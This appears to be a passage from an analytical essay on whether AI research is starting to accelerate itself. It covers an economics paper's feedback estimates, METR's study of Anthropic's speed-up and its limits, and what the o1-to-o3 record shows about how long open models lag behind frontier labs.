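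The model also fits countries better than companies. OpenAI does not have its own economy and sells its models to businesses around the world, so much of the benefit from using them goes to others. Its closest equivalent to the hardware loop is spending its revenue on more chips, but Google and Anthropic can do the same.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

In his essay after R1, Dario Amodei suggested how a lead in AI could grow. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models, at least temporarily. Because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). He called this a possibility and was unsure whether such a lead would last. His argument is about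 a group of countries, so it gives no reason to expect OpenAI to gain an advantage over Anthropic.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if laboratories added no more researchers or chips. Better AI must raise research output, more research must produce better algorithms, and better algorithms must improve AI. The paper measures each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the combined strength of the loop is greater than 1. Below that level, new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

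They estimated that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the ECI raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents was 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and 15% to four times. They concluded that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect had been growing and might reach 15% before long. They also stressed how uncertain their data and model were.

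Weaker feedback could still help a leader. At 9% a point, AI that is 8 points better would roughly double research productivity. But if the follower can buy the leader's released model and use it for research, it loses only the difference between that model and the one the leader uses internally. To gain the most from this feedback, a leader would therefore keep its best research models to itself, as Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies would eventually do.

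Gains from using AI in AI research might also fail to carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient, where a program can check the result, without improving as quickly at running factories or planning military operations. A lead in AI research alone would then be much less than a decisive advantage. They also list bottlenecks, including a shortage of chips for experiments. Faster AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. The paper cites an estimate that experiments and other work outside final training runs took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

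The strongest direct evidence came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR used test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three better than anything the public had seen. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

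That finding has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure in the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.
- Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to list its shares, at a valuation it hoped would reach $1.4 trillion. He also describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors.
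- Some Anthropic employees reported in informal surveys that AI had made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR warned that this was not firm evidence, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*, a Turkish news report.

According to the same report, METR did not think AI could yet contribute much on its own to the critical stages of training new models. METR measured well-defined tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

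If METR is right, Anthropic has sped up a great deal, but this does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues. According to 80,000 Hours, the line through Anthropic's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. If progress were accelerating by itself, the line would keep getting steeper, and a single change in slope is not enough to show this. Lead author Tom Cunningham also works at METR, so the two studies are not fully independent.

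METR's result is also weak evidence about the lag, because METR examined only one company. If Anthropic alone doubled its speed, its lead might grow as in the earlier example, where a 7-point gap tripled in a year. If open laboratories gained as much from AI coding tools, their lag would halve and the leader's relative advantage would stay the same. Examining DeepSeek or Moonshot as closely would help decide between these possibilities.

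### What the o1-to-o3 record can show

METR dates the change at Anthropic to October 2025, after OpenAI had released o1-preview, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Open models passed o3 and GPT-5 in early 2026, so the feedback might already have affected the last part of that catching up. But nobody had established that the feedback existed when OpenAI was moving from o1 to o3, and researchers were still doing most of the work.

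The record is good evidence of how quickly knowledge spread under those conditions. The lag of open models lengthened after o1 but did not keep growing with each release. In Sytsma's terms, we would expect this pattern if copying was strong and the leaders kept renewing an outside advantage, such as more chips or better data. It does not suggest that OpenAI's lead was itself helping the company get further ahead.

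The o1-to-o3 period cannot show what would happen if AI did most of the research, because neither side's research had sped up in that way. Copying might speed up by the same factor as the leader's research, as Kokotajlo's correction suggests, or a shortage of chips might keep followers at their old pace. OpenAI gained no decisive advantage from a lead of several months in 2025, but this is only weak evidence that an equally long lead would be harmless after such a speed-up.

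The record also doesn't show how followers would cope if the leader stopped releasing its best models. OpenAI released o1 and a weaker version of o3 within months of announcing them, which gave rivals a target and outputs to learn from. A company that kept a much better model for its own research would deprive them of both, but it would also give up the revenue Christiano thought it would need. Its lead could then grow for some time before any comparison of released models revealed it.
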